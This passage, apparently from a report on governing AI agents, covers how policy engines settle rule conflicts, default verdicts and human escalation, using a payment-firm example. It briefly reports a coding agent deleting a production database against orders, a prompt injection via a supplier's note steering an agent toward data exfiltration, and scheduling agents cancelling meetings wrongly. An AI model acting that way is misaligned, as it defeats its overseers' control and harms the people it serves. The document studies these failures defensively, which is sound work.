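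The paper is inconsistent about how to resolve conflicting rules. When Raghav and colleagues describe UPA's policy language, they leave out priority and compare effects first, so no permission can override a prohibition. The two versions would produce opposite results for a permission with priority 200 and a limit with priority 100. Anyone who builds the system has to choose one version and test that case.

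### Naming the exception

Another approach is to state which of two particular rules prevails. A rule like this is a meta-policy, because it is about other rules. Joshi and colleagues give an example in AgenticRei that concerns exporting data:

- A prohibition stops every agent from exporting regulated data.
- A permission lets an agent export regulated data if it presents a credential from a particular compliance authority, which the policy names.
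- A meta-policy gives this permission precedence over this prohibition.

An agent can export the data only if it has the right credential from the right issuer. The permission then applies, and the meta-policy ranks it above the ban.

A numbered system could reach the same verdicts as this policy if it checked the credential's issuer and gave the permission a higher number. Joshi and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they argue that systems with simple lists of rules cannot express the policy. The advantage of the meta-policy is that it covers only these two rules, whereas raising a number could also override an unrelated ban, as with the sanctions rule. An auditor can also see exactly which exception someone intended, and a higher authority can control who may write meta-policies.

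The drawback of stating which rule takes precedence is that someone has to anticipate each conflict. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and although most will never clash, a new rule may clash with several old ones. The statements can also form a circle, with rule A above B, B above C and C above A. Dong and colleagues use a form of logic programming that forbids such circles. It allows administrators to rank particular rules and to write general statements of precedence, such as "final rules override ordinary ones".

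### One invoice under every method

The $6,000 invoice shows how much depends on the method. Suppose it is 15:00 and these rules are in force:

- In March, the finance director signed a contract that requires an agent to pay this supplier's invoices by 17:00 on the due date.
- The finance director also wrote a permission, with priority 50, for payment agents to pay this supplier's invoices in full.
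- At noon today, the treasury, which reports to the finance director, published the $2,000 limit with priority 100.

The permission matters because XACML, Cedar and UPA don't weigh a duty against a prohibition. In XACML, an "obligation" is something the enforcement point must do along with the verdict, such as recording it, and UPA uses the word similarly. The duty to pay by 17:00 is neither a permission nor a refusal, so without the separate permission, the limit would be the only rule that applied and all three would refuse.

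With the permission in place, the verdicts differ:

| Method | Verdict | Reason | Duty to pay by 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition prevails (Cedar, deny-overrides, permit-unless-deny) | Refuse | The limit applies | Unmet |
| Permission prevails (permit-overrides, deny-unless-permit) | Pay | The permission applies | Met |
| First-applicable | Depends on the list | The earlier rule decides | Met only if the permission comes first |
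| More specific rule prevails | Pay | The permission names one supplier, and the limit covers all of them | Met |
| More specific rule prevails, but the limit is final | Refuse | A final rule beats an ordinary one | Unmet |
| Higher number prevails | Refuse | 100 beats 50 | Unmet |
| Newer rule prevails | Refuse | The limit dates from today and the permission from March | Unmet |
| Higher authority prevails | Pay | The finance director outranks the treasury | Met |
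| UPA | Refuse | The limit has the higher number, and would also win a tie | Unmet |
| Meta-policy for contract payments | Pay if the agent has the finance director's credential | The meta-policy ranks the permission above the limit | Met only with the credential |
| SARC, with no precedence set in advance | Wait for a person | The limit blocks the payment, and nothing ranks the contract against it | Open |

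A decision to pay isn't necessarily the better one. If the treasury cut the limit because someone was sending false invoices in this supplier's name, following the more specific rule would send the money to the fraudster.

The duty to pay remains after a refusal. The treasury could give the agent a dispensation, but the firm would still owe the money, because only the supplier can release it from the contract. AgenticRei's alert about an unmet obligation would come only at 17:00, when the firm is already in breach. An alert at the moment of refusal would leave two hours to find a solution.

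The treasury could also have looked for such cases at noon, before it published the limit. Each hour, its agents attempt about 60 payments above $2,000, so about 300 would come up before 17:00. Checking which of these a contract required that day would have shown the treasury which exceptions to consider.

### Can agents settle conflicts themselves?

In SARC, Besanson requires designers either to set precedence between conflicting rules in advance or to have the system escalate the conflict. Agents may not negotiate a solution in ordinary language, because nobody could audit the result. If one agent's rules block an action, another agent's rules can't unblock it.

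Other designs leave more to the agents. Bandara and colleagues have a language model work out which rules apply and whether they conflict. In the design by Pitt and colleagues, agents vote on their common rules, and the organisations that use JustAct negotiate changes to their shared agreement.

The best argument for letting a model decide which rule prevails is that no one can rank every pair of rules in advance. A fixed method gives the same result for the $6,000 invoice whatever the treasury's reason for cutting the limit. A model could assess whether the limit was meant to cover debts the firm already owed, and might give a sensible answer in a case nobody foresaw.

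The system could record the whole negotiation, so Besanson's claim that the result would be unauditable is too strong. An auditor could read what the agents wrote, but couldn't confirm that their stated reasons produced the decision or that they would decide the same way again. With a fixed method, the auditor can check the decision by applying the same rules to the same facts.

A model might also ignore the firm's guidance on which rule matters more. Baracaldo cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after it was clearly told to change nothing. If the model is allowed to decide that a contract matters more than the limit, an attacker can exploit this by sending an invoice that refers to an urgent contract.

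Deciding that a rule doesn't apply to a case has the same effect as changing the rule for that case. The payment agents can settle a conflict between two rules they made themselves, such as rules about date formats, by voting or any other method. But if they voted to exempt an invoice from the treasury's limit, they would be changing a limit they have no authority over.

An agent could still help resolve the conflict by asking the supplier to accept payment the next morning, which would give the treasury time to consider an exception. The supplier has the authority to extend its own deadline, so this would remove the conflict without overriding either rule. The agent should get the extension in writing, and the firm should decide beforehand what the agent may offer in return.

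A fixed rule can also use a model's output as evidence. In one UPA example, a language model scores a request for signs of an attack, and a rule with a threshold of 0.80 uses that score to decide whether to deny the request. The payment firm could have a model estimate whether an invoice falls under a contract, and send uncertain cases to a person. The ranking of the rules would stay fixed, but a wrong score would still produce a wrong verdict. Besanson warns that such a check is as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to control.

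### When several people have to consent

Some conflicts arise because an action affects several people and only some of them agree to it. Besanson calls the people or organisations that agents act for "principals" and distinguishes two ways to combine their consent.

Under all-of consent, every relevant principal has to agree, so each has a veto. A purchase might need authorisation from the employee who requested it, approval from a manager and a budget from the finance department. Under any-of consent, one qualified principal is enough. In a hospital, any senior clinician might be able to authorise an emergency exception.

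The choice affects both delays and mistakes. Suppose there are three possible approvers, each available 90% of the time, and each would wrongly approve a bad payment 5% of the time. If they act independently, the results are:

| Consent needed | Chance that enough approvers are available | Chance of approving a bad payment if all three review it |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | About 0.01% |
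| Any two | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 14.3% |

Requiring approval from two of the three is a compromise that fits neither of Besanson's categories. It would suit the payment firm if a missed deadline and a bad payment cost about the same. If approvers tend to rely on one another's judgement, extra approvals catch fewer mistakes than these figures indicate.

SARC requires all-of consent unless the designer has declared otherwise and specified who qualifies. If a situation seems to call for a different combination at runtime, the system escalates it. This default is sensible because a system that silently accepts any one person's consent could make payments that the others would have vetoed. The designer still has to plan for absences, or one person on holiday could hold up every purchase.

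Contracts complicate this because they bind two parties. In Besanson's design, each rule lists the principals whose authority must be present for the rule to take effect. An agent could therefore escape a contractual restriction by leaving out the other party's authority, so the system has to treat incomplete consent as sufficient reason to refuse an action.

The consent rule should also specify whether the approvers must be different people. OASIS describes high-value transactions that need approval from more than one individual, each acting in a different capacity. If the firm checks only the capacities, a manager who also controls the budget could give both approvals for a purchase.

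## What happens when no decision is reached

The methods for resolving conflicts all choose between verdicts, so they can't help when there is no verdict. Suppose an agent proposes a $1,500 payment, and the decision point returns neither a permission nor a refusal. The payment still either goes out or doesn't. The default decision is the outcome that applies in such cases. If the designer doesn't choose one, the outcome depends on how the software fails.

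### Five causes

| Cause | Example at the payment firm | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the action | An agent proposes the firm's first payment in a cryptocurrency | Refuse, and tell the treasury about the gap |
| Information is missing | The request doesn't include the amount | Suspend the payment and fetch the amount |
| The engine fails or times out | A rule divides by a budget of zero | Retry, or use another copy of the engine |
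| The authority is out of reach | The link to the treasury's server is down | Apply the limits set in advance for lost links |
| The agents fail to agree | Two agents want the same $3,000 | Suspend both payments and apply a tie-break |

Responding to every failure to reach a decision in the same way, whatever the cause, wastes time or lets errors through. A retry may help after a timeout, but not when no rule covers the action, because the result will be the same every time. If the system refuses a payment because the amount is missing, it delays a payment it could have checked a second later.

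AgenticRei denies an action by default when a rule is missing, a timeout occurs or the engine has an internal error. This single default is easy to test, and it means no internal failure can let an action through. Joshi and colleagues write the refusal of uncovered actions into each policy as a meta-policy, where the policy's author can see it, but the refusal after a failure is built into the engine. However, a crashed engine and a missing rule produce the same verdict. If the log also recorded the cause, the firm could report crashes to its engineers and missing rules to the treasury.

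### XACML's four results

In version 3.0 of the XACML standard, OASIS defines four results:

- **Permit:** the agent may act.
- **Deny:** the agent may not act.
- **Not applicable:** no policy applies to the request.
- **Indeterminate:** the decision point cannot evaluate the request, for example because a fact is missing, the network failed while it was fetching a policy, or a rule contains an error.

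OASIS's draft of the next version, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), keeps these four results. It makes XACML the XML form of the ACAL model, which now contains the rules for reaching each result. If the link to the decision point is down, the gateway receives none of these results, so it also needs its own time limit.

A missing fact doesn't always produce "indeterminate". Unless the policy writer has marked the fact as required, the decision point treats it as an empty set of values, and in version 3.0 a match against an empty set counts as false. A prohibition whose target is "amount above $2,000" therefore doesn't apply to a payment with no amount, as with Microsoft's toolkit. The treasury should mark the amount as required.

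"Allow unless" rules have a similar weakness. OASIS gives the example of a policy that allows access unless the person is a credit risk. If the server with the credit records is down, or the person can keep the record from being published, the policy may allow access it should refuse. At the payment firm, "pay unless the supplier is in dispute" would fail the same way. It is safer to permit payment only when the records confirm there is no dispute.

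When a required fact is missing, the decision point can list what it needs, and the enforcement point can add the values and resubmit the request. The decision point must not list a fact that the request already contained, so the exchange cannot go on forever. The decision point can withhold the list, because an attacker could use it to learn what the policy checks.

### Errors that could change the verdict

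An error in one rule doesn't always matter. Inside the decision point, XACML distinguishes three kinds of "indeterminate", according to what the result could have been without the error:

- Indeterminate{D} could have been a denial but not a permission.
- Indeterminate{P} could have been a permission but not a denial.
- Indeterminate{DP} could have been either.

Suppose the firm combines its payment limit with a permission for approved suppliers, and uses deny-overrides, so that a refusal prevails.

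| The limit | The supplier permission | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Fails with an error | Deny |
| Fails with an error | Permits | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Fails with an error | Doesn't apply | Indeterminate{D} |
| Doesn't apply | Fails with an error | Indeterminate{P} |

In the first case, the system can ignore the error because the limit would have overridden the permission anyway. In the second, the failed limit might have refused the payment, so the permission alone isn't enough to approve it.

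The decision point returns all three kinds to the enforcement point as plain "indeterminate", sometimes with a code for the type of error. A firm that wants to treat the three kinds differently has to do so within its policies.

Deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny ignore errors, so they don't use the finer kinds. Under permit-unless-deny, a $50,000 payment goes through if the limit rule fails with an error and no other rule denies the payment.

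### Enforcement points with a bias

XACML also specifies how an enforcement point can treat each result.

| Result | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Deny | Block | Block | Block |
| Not applicable | Undefined | Block | Allow |
| Indeterminate | Undefined | Block | Allow |

The standard leaves a base enforcement point's behaviour undefined when no decision is reached, so two products can both follow the standard and do opposite things. A firm that uses one has to find out what its product does. An enforcement point with either bias can still query another decision point or resubmit the request before it acts.

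The bias also determines what happens when a verdict comes with a duty that the enforcement point can't carry out. Suppose the bank gateway must record every refusal, but its log is full. A permit-biased gateway would then allow a payment that the policy refused. A deny-biased gateway would block a permitted payment if it couldn't carry out a duty attached to the permission.

OASIS strongly recommends a policy that turns "not applicable" into a denial. Many web servers treat it as permission, which is risky because the same web address can be written in several ways, and a rule that blocks one spelling may not match another. If an operator mistakenly starts the decision point without specifying which policy to evaluate, it returns "not applicable" for every request, and a permit-biased gateway allows them all.

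### Comparing the defaults

| Default | Where it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Delay is cheap and a wrong action is hard to undo | Useful or urgent work stops |
| Permit | The action is harmless and delay is costly | An attacker who can cause failures can get actions approved |
| Suspend | A verdict is likely to arrive before the deadline | The action waits forever, or conditions change while it waits |
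| Keep the last valid rule | A new version of a rule fails to load | The old rule may be the one the authority wanted to replace |
| Take a reversible substitute action | A smaller step preserves the choice | The substitute may be harder to reverse than it seemed |

A suspended action should not stay suspended indefinitely. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires a "hold" to record the unresolved condition, what would reactivate the action, a deadline, and the outcome if the deadline passes. That outcome can be a denial, an escalation or a record that the matter is unresolved, but never permission to act.

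When an event reactivates a waiting action, the system evaluates every rule again from the start. Suppose a payment is waiting for a missing tax number, and the treasury withdraws the agent's permission to pay in the meantime. When the number arrives, the payment fails the new check. *Faramesh* (2026) describes an agent control layer whose "defer" verdict works in much the same way. New information, a timeout or a person's response changes the recorded state, and the same function then evaluates the action again.

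Keeping the last valid version of a rule helps when a new version fails to load, but not when a fact is missing or no rule covers the action. The system also shouldn't reuse an old decision when it can't reach a new one, because earlier permission to pay a supplier isn't evidence that a new invoice is genuine.

An agent can take a substitute action to allow more time for a decision. It could move $1,500 into a reserve account that the firm owns, so that the money is ready when the decision arrives. It could also schedule the transfer for 16:55 and cancel it if a refusal comes first, but this amounts to delayed permission, because the money goes out if no decision comes.

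In the AAM/5C model, Goujon requires, as a design target, that agents be able to reverse within five minutes any action they take without a person. Someone has to choose the means of reversal beforehand, either a saved earlier state or a compensating action that the firm has tested. The same reversibility test suits substitute actions, which also need their own permission.

### When agents fail to agree

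If agents in AAM/5C disagree about a shared resource, they first try local mediation. If that fails, the system suspends the action. Suspending it prevents incompatible actions but doesn't ensure that the agents ever decide. Goujon cites a 1985 proof that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail. The model relies on delays eventually becoming bounded, and has no mechanism yet for getting out of periods when they aren't. A firm that adopts it should therefore give each suspended action a deadline.

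#### Tied votes

Four agents vote on whether to pay a suspicious invoice and split two to two. If a proposal needs a majority to pass, the agents don't pay. But if the question had been whether to hold the invoice, the same tie would have led them to pay it. The rules should therefore specify the outcome of a tie, regardless of how the question is worded.

If each of four agents is equally likely to vote for either of two options, they tie 37.5% of the time. With 100 agents, this falls to about 8%. An odd number of agents prevents such ties only if all of them vote. A random draw is good enough to break a tie over a date format. For a tie over a payment, the group could give one agent a casting vote or leave the existing decision in place.

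#### Missing quorums

A quorum is the minimum number of agents that must take part in or support a decision. Suppose five agents need four matching votes, which protects them against one compromised member. If two or more agents are offline, the rest can't decide even if they agree. If each agent is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, too few are available in about 2.3% of votes.

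Requiring only three votes would cut that to about 0.1% but remove the protection against a compromised agent. Requiring only a majority of the reachable agents would be worse. If a network fault split the five into groups of three and two, each group could reach its own decision, and both might pay the same invoice. It is safer to keep the quorum fixed and let a separate authority decide urgent cases.

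#### Circular waiting

One agent has reserved the firm's euro account and needs the dollar account to finish a transfer. Another has reserved the dollar account and needs the euro account. Each waits for the other, so neither can continue.

Two agents deadlock when one has reserved the dollar account, the other has reserved the euro account, and each is waiting for the account the other holds. This can't happen if every agent must reserve the dollar account before the euro account. A time limit also works, since an agent that waits too long can release what it holds and try again. The agents should wait for random periods before retrying, or they may collide repeatedly. AAM/5C assigns a mediator to detect such deadlocks.

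Outdated information can also leave an agent waiting. *Completeness and Performance Of The APO Algorithm* (2014) analyses a method in which an agent must lock others before mediating between them, and must give way to agents of higher priority. Its proof includes a case in which an agent waits for a higher-priority agent to mediate, unaware that the other agent no longer plans to. Once an agent has sent invitations to a mediation session, the method avoids deadlock because each recipient either accepts or replies "wait", and the sender then starts or cancels the session.

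Sometimes the rules themselves create a circular wait. If a payment agent may not pay until the supplier's agent confirms delivery, and the supplier's agent may not deliver until it receives payment, no locking order will prevent it. Someone has to change one of the rules, for example by allowing a deposit.

### When refusing does harm

The argument for "deny when in doubt" is that an agent can usually retry a refused action but may be unable to undo a harmful one. Denying by default also gives an attacker less to gain from breaking the decision point, because doing so can stop a firm's payments but can't get a forbidden one approved.

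This argument is weaker when the agent has a duty to act. If the decision point fails at 16:50 and an invoice is due at 17:00, a denial makes the firm miss its deadline, and the firm still owes the money even if the result is called "no decision". In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, the system can't record a case as fulfilled while a required duty is unresolved, and any remaining duties have to stay on the record. The firm can reduce the harm by submitting payments early enough to retry and by permitting agents in advance to ask suppliers for an extension.

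A denial can be more dangerous for a robot than for a software agent. If a warehouse robot is halfway across a forklift lane when the check on its next movement times out, refusing the movement leaves it in the lane. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that a blocked message leaves nothing behind in the physical world, but a robot still has a position, a load and people near it.

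The design therefore monitors movements after they begin and can stop them, start a recovery or hand control to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a run, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded within the rules. None of the five alternatives tested detected violations during execution, although those with governance checks were equally good at filtering actions beforehand. All of these results come from simulation.

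In the warehouse, moving to the nearest safe place would be a better default than stopping. The system should choose that place and authorise the route before the robot enters the lane, and the permission should last until the robot leaves it. But if the robot's sensors have failed, moving may be more dangerous than standing still, so the default depends on what has failed.

### Choosing a default by expected cost

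Let *p* be the probability that the action is acceptable, *A* the cost of wrongly allowing it and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Then

expected cost of allowing = (1 − p) × A

expected cost of blocking = p × B

Allowing is cheaper when

p > A ÷ (A + B)

Suppose the decision point times out on a $1,500 payment that is due today. A wrong payment would lose the whole $1,500 and a late one would cost $100, so allowing the payment has the lower expected cost if more than 93.75% (1,500 ÷ 1,600) of such payments are acceptable. If 98% are acceptable, the expected cost is $30 for allowing the payment and $98 for blocking it.

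Suspension may be better than either. If waiting a few minutes costs $2 and gives a 90% chance of a correct verdict before the deadline, with the payment allowed if none arrives, the expected cost is

$2 + 10% × $30 = $5

If the payment isn't due for a week and a delay costs only $1, the expected cost is $0.98 for blocking and $30 for allowing. The same rule can therefore need a different default depending on the day.

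The relevant probability is that a payment is acceptable when no decision arrives, which may differ from the probability for ordinary payments. An attacker who can overload the decision point will do so while submitting false invoices. If only 80% of payments during an overload are acceptable, allowing one costs $300 on average and blocking it costs $80, so refusing is the better default.

One failure can also affect many actions. An hour's outage at the payment firm would leave 600 payments without a verdict, so any default that allows payments needs a cap on the total. When a wrong action could cost $1,000,000 and a delay only $100, the threshold for allowing the action is 99.99%. Few firms can estimate a probability that precisely, so they should refuse such actions or suspend them until a person decides, and set a separate rule for what happens if that person doesn't answer.

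## Handing a decision to a person

A suspended action often waits for a person to decide. This works well for one unusual invoice. If 60 invoices arrive every hour, or the officer is at lunch, the firm also has to plan how long an agent waits, what happens if nobody answers, and how to tell whether the person is really checking.

### Approving, monitoring or deciding on use

A person can approve each action before it happens, monitor the agents and step in, or decide when to use the system at all.

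| Role | Common name | At the payment firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Human in the loop | A treasury officer confirms every payment above $2,000 | Takes time, and attention fades |
| Monitors and intervenes | Human on the loop | An officer watches payments go out and can stop an agent | May notice too late |
| Decides when to use the system | Human in command | The finance director suspends the agents during a fraud investigation | Doesn't check individual payments |

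A payment that needs approval waits until the approver acts, but a monitored payment goes out unless the monitor stops it, so monitoring protects the firm only if the monitor has time to react. The agents make ten payments a minute, and an officer who spots a bad one will usually be too late to stop it. Holding every payment for ten minutes would give the officer a chance to stop bad ones, but about 100 payments would then be on hold at any moment.

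The finance director makes decisions that cover many payments at once, such as barring agents from paying new suppliers or switching the agents off for a week. These decisions take little time however many payments there are.

Users tend to move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

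Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. The interruptions show that people were watching, but not that they would catch a dangerous action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

### One escalation from start to finish

Kaptein and colleagues describe human approval as an action that a policy can call for, not a form of governance in itself. The policy still has to specify when to ask, what to show the person and what their approval permits. In the Five-Plane architecture of June 2026, Tallam defines "escalate" as an operation that suspends the agent, sends the decision to a higher authority and resumes the agent only when that authority answers.

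Suppose the treasury lets its officers approve payments above the limit. An escalation might go like this:

1. At 14:10, an agent proposes a $5,000 payment, and a rule refers it to a person because of the amount.
2. The system looks up which officer is on duty for that office's payments.
3. The officer receives the payee, the amount, the limit and the steps that led to the request.
4. The payment waits while the agent works on other invoices.
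5. At 14:16, the officer approves it.
6. If the officer hadn't answered by 14:30, the request would have gone to a colleague.
7. The system checks the payment against the current rules and sends it.

#### The trigger and the person

In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose a shared service that handles escalations for all of a firm's agents. They suggest asking a person when an action has a large financial effect, when the agent's confidence is low, when a case doesn't resemble earlier ones, or when regulations require it. The amount of a payment is a more reliable trigger than the agent's confidence, because an agent can be confident and still be wrong.

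Escalating to a person early leaves less to undo. Tallam's system can escalate when the agent forms its plan, before it has bought any euros or written to the supplier. If the system waits until the agent is about to send the money, the agent may already have done both.

In Cheng and Cheng's design, the service looks up the right person by role when the request is made, so a rule can name "the manager of the office that received the invoice" and still work after that manager leaves. Tallam's design lets an agent escalate a decision to a higher authority that can be a person, an agent with more powers or an automated workflow, so a firm that wants a person to decide has to specify that.

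#### What the person sees

A person who sees only the final step of a task may not notice that it is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that describes only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

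Hossain and colleagues recommend showing four things:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact action that will run, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's description
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps
- the evidence for that effect, including any gaps

At the payment firm, the request "Pay $5,000 to an approved supplier" gives the officer little information. If the request also showed that the agent had added the receiving account ten minutes ago, the officer would have a reason to phone the supplier.

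#### Waiting, answering and resuming

While a request is pending, the system has to save everything the agent needs to continue. For a payment that is about to go out, Tallam lists the payment's contents, a checkpoint to return to, and a unique code for the request. If the system sends the payment twice by mistake, the bank can use the code to recognise the duplicate. The agent should also release anything that others need, such as a reserved account. Otherwise, one slow reviewer could hold up several agents.

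The person may want to do more than say yes or no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the user confirm a proposed action, or take back control to change its details or add information. In the Five-Plane architecture, the person can answer with any of the system's six operations. For example, an officer could reduce the payment, restrict the agent to this one supplier, hold the payment until there is proof of delivery, or refer it to the finance director.

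Tallam gives "pause" an optional time limit and "defer" a deadline, but gives "escalate" neither. In Cheng and Cheng's system, the agent either checks repeatedly for an answer or supplies an address where the service can deliver it, and neither method has a time limit. A firm that builds either design has to add a time limit and a rule for what happens when it runs out.

When the answer arrives, the system should confirm that the payment is still the one the officer saw. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the details the person reviewed and require a new check if those details change. Without this, an agent could get approval to pay one bank account and then pay another. The system should also reject an answer that arrives after the request has expired, or the firm might pay an invoice that a second officer has already refused.

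### When the person doesn't answer

In *Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues (2004) introduce Kaa, a component of KAoS that can adjust the rules itself while agents are working. Policies limit what Kaa may change, so its power comes from the people who write them. There are four ways to divide a decision between Kaa and a person:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Possible use at the payment firm |
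|---|---|---|
| Kaa alone | Kaa | Moving unused budget from one agent to another |
| Person alone | The person, however long it takes | Lifting a ban on a supplier under investigation |
| Person first | The person, or Kaa if the person doesn't answer | Raising a limit from $2,000 to $2,500 for a contract payment due today |
| Kaa first | Kaa, with the person as backup | Restoring an agent's permissions after a fault |

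In one case, the decision is about a network relay, a machine that passes signals between machines that can't reach each other directly. The operator gets the first chance to decide, and Kaa decides if the operator doesn't respond. This keeps the network running when the operator is busy or cut off.

But an attacker could cause the silence by blocking the operator's messages, so the policies should give Kaa less freedom than the operator has. For example, they could let Kaa raise a payment limit by $500 for one hour but never remove the limit.

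Kaa can also help when a machine can't do what a rule requires. Suppose a robot has to sound a beeper before it moves, to warn people nearby, and the beeper fails. If the robot follows the rule, it can't move, even to get out of the way. Kaa could waive the duty, but then the robot would move without warning anyone. A better policy would let Kaa replace the beep with another warning, such as a flashing light, and let only a person waive the duty completely.

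### How long an agent should wait

Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California, gave each member of a research group an agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the system's builders discovered that a fixed time limit can work badly.

Friday learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask. At first, once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in the meeting room with no idea whether the user was coming. The researchers then had it decide for itself after five minutes without an answer. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock, there were some serious mistakes:

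- A Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- When the five minutes ran out, another Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- One meeting was delayed almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because a Friday kept applying a rule it had learned correctly.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

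Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a sequence of steps the agent plans in advance. They write H when the human has control, A when the agent does, and D when the agent makes more time for the decision, for example by delaying a meeting. H(5)A means the agent gives the human five minutes and then decides itself. In this notation, Kaa's four arrangements are A, H, HA and AH, with Kaa as the agent.

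To compare strategies, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely an answer is by a given time, how much the delay would harm everyone involved, and how much harm getting more time would cause. It then chooses the strategy with the highest expected value.

#### A stopping rule

In a simple version, the agent asks a person and has to choose when to take over. Suppose the person answers at a constant rate *r* per minute, so that the chance of still having no answer after *t* minutes is e^(−rt). Let *q* be the amount by which the person's decision is better than the agent's, and *C(t)* the cost of a delay of *t* minutes. If the agent takes over after *T* minutes, its expected gain over deciding immediately is

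G(T) = q(1 − e^(−rT)) − ∫₀ᵀ C′(t) e^(−rt) dt

The first part is the person's advantage times the chance of an answer in time. The second adds up the cost of each further moment of delay, times the chance that the agent is still waiting then. Differentiating gives

G′(T) = e^(−rT) × [r × q − C′(T)]

The gain keeps rising as long as the expression in brackets is positive, so the agent should wait while

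r × q > C′(T)

In other words, it should wait while the response rate times the person's quality advantage exceeds the marginal cost of delay. Suppose the rate is 0.1 a minute, the advantage is 40 and the cost of delay is 0.25t². The marginal cost is then 0.5t, and

0.1 × 40 = 0.5t, so t = 8 minutes

| Agent takes over after | Chance of an answer by then | Expected gain over deciding immediately |
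|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 11.2 |
| 8 minutes | 55% | 12.5 |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 4.9 |
| Never | 100% eventually | −10 |

Waiting forever for an answer is worse here than not asking, which was the problem with the first version of Friday. The model doesn't include a penalty for interrupting the person. If interrupting carries a penalty of more than 12.5, the agent shouldn't ask.

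The right time limit varies widely. Users of Electric Elves took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. With the other figures unchanged, the agent should wait 16 minutes for someone at a desk but only 80 seconds for someone on a handheld device, because a longer wait probably won't produce an answer. If the person's advantage were 400 instead of 40, the eight-minute wait would become 80 minutes. This is why a single five-minute limit failed. Scerri and colleagues calculate that such a limit works when the agent decides about as well as the user but works badly when the user is ten times better.

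The rule gives a switching time only if the harm from delay also accelerates. If each minute of delay does the same harm, the agent should either wait as long as it takes or not ask at all. With an invoice, delay does almost no harm until the due date, when it brings a late fee. The agent should wait until shortly before the due date, and then take over only if the fee is larger than the advantage of having a person decide.

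#### Buying time

Suppose the agent can ask the supplier for an extension that sets the cost of delay back by eight minutes. An agent that does this after waiting eight minutes is back where it started, when waiting was worth about 12.5. The extension is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

By the same logic, the agent could keep asking for extensions, like the Friday that delayed a meeting almost 50 times. Scerri and colleagues' model can penalise each delay more than the last, because a third delay annoys people more than the first. They also show that delaying helps most when the person is moderately likely to answer. If the person is very unlikely to answer, the extra time is wasted, and if an answer is about to arrive, the agent doesn't need it.

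The revised system ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of these choices. Its developers, who were also its users, report that the choices were consistently sensible. Some users still wanted certain decisions to always come to them, so the developers let them set constraints that the agent's calculations couldn't override.

The payment firm needs such constraints too, because the stopping rule assumes that the agent is allowed to decide. An agent with a $2,000 limit still may not pay $5,000 when the eight minutes run out. It can only leave the payment blocked, ask another officer or ask the supplier for an extension.

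### Does human review work?

If each review takes two minutes, the 60 payments an hour above $2,000 would keep two reviewers fully occupied. Two wouldn't be enough in practice, because payments arrive unevenly and the reviewers would have no spare time to clear the queue that builds up. With a third reviewer, the average payment would wait just under a minute before review, under standard queueing assumptions.

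Even when there are enough reviewers, they may miss mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. To test whether reviewers are careful, researchers have to include requests that people ought to refuse.

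Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment and didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People did much better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

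| Study | Unsafe requests | Share that people refused when approving each action |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | One in a whole session | 13.6% |

The people, tasks and prompts differed, so the table can't show why the rates are so far apart. One likely reason is that people look harder when they keep finding problems. Bad payments would be rare at the payment firm, so the lowest figure is the most relevant. On the other hand, unlike the testers, who had nothing at stake, a treasury officer would have a job to lose. Anthropic sells the automated check that it compared with the testers.

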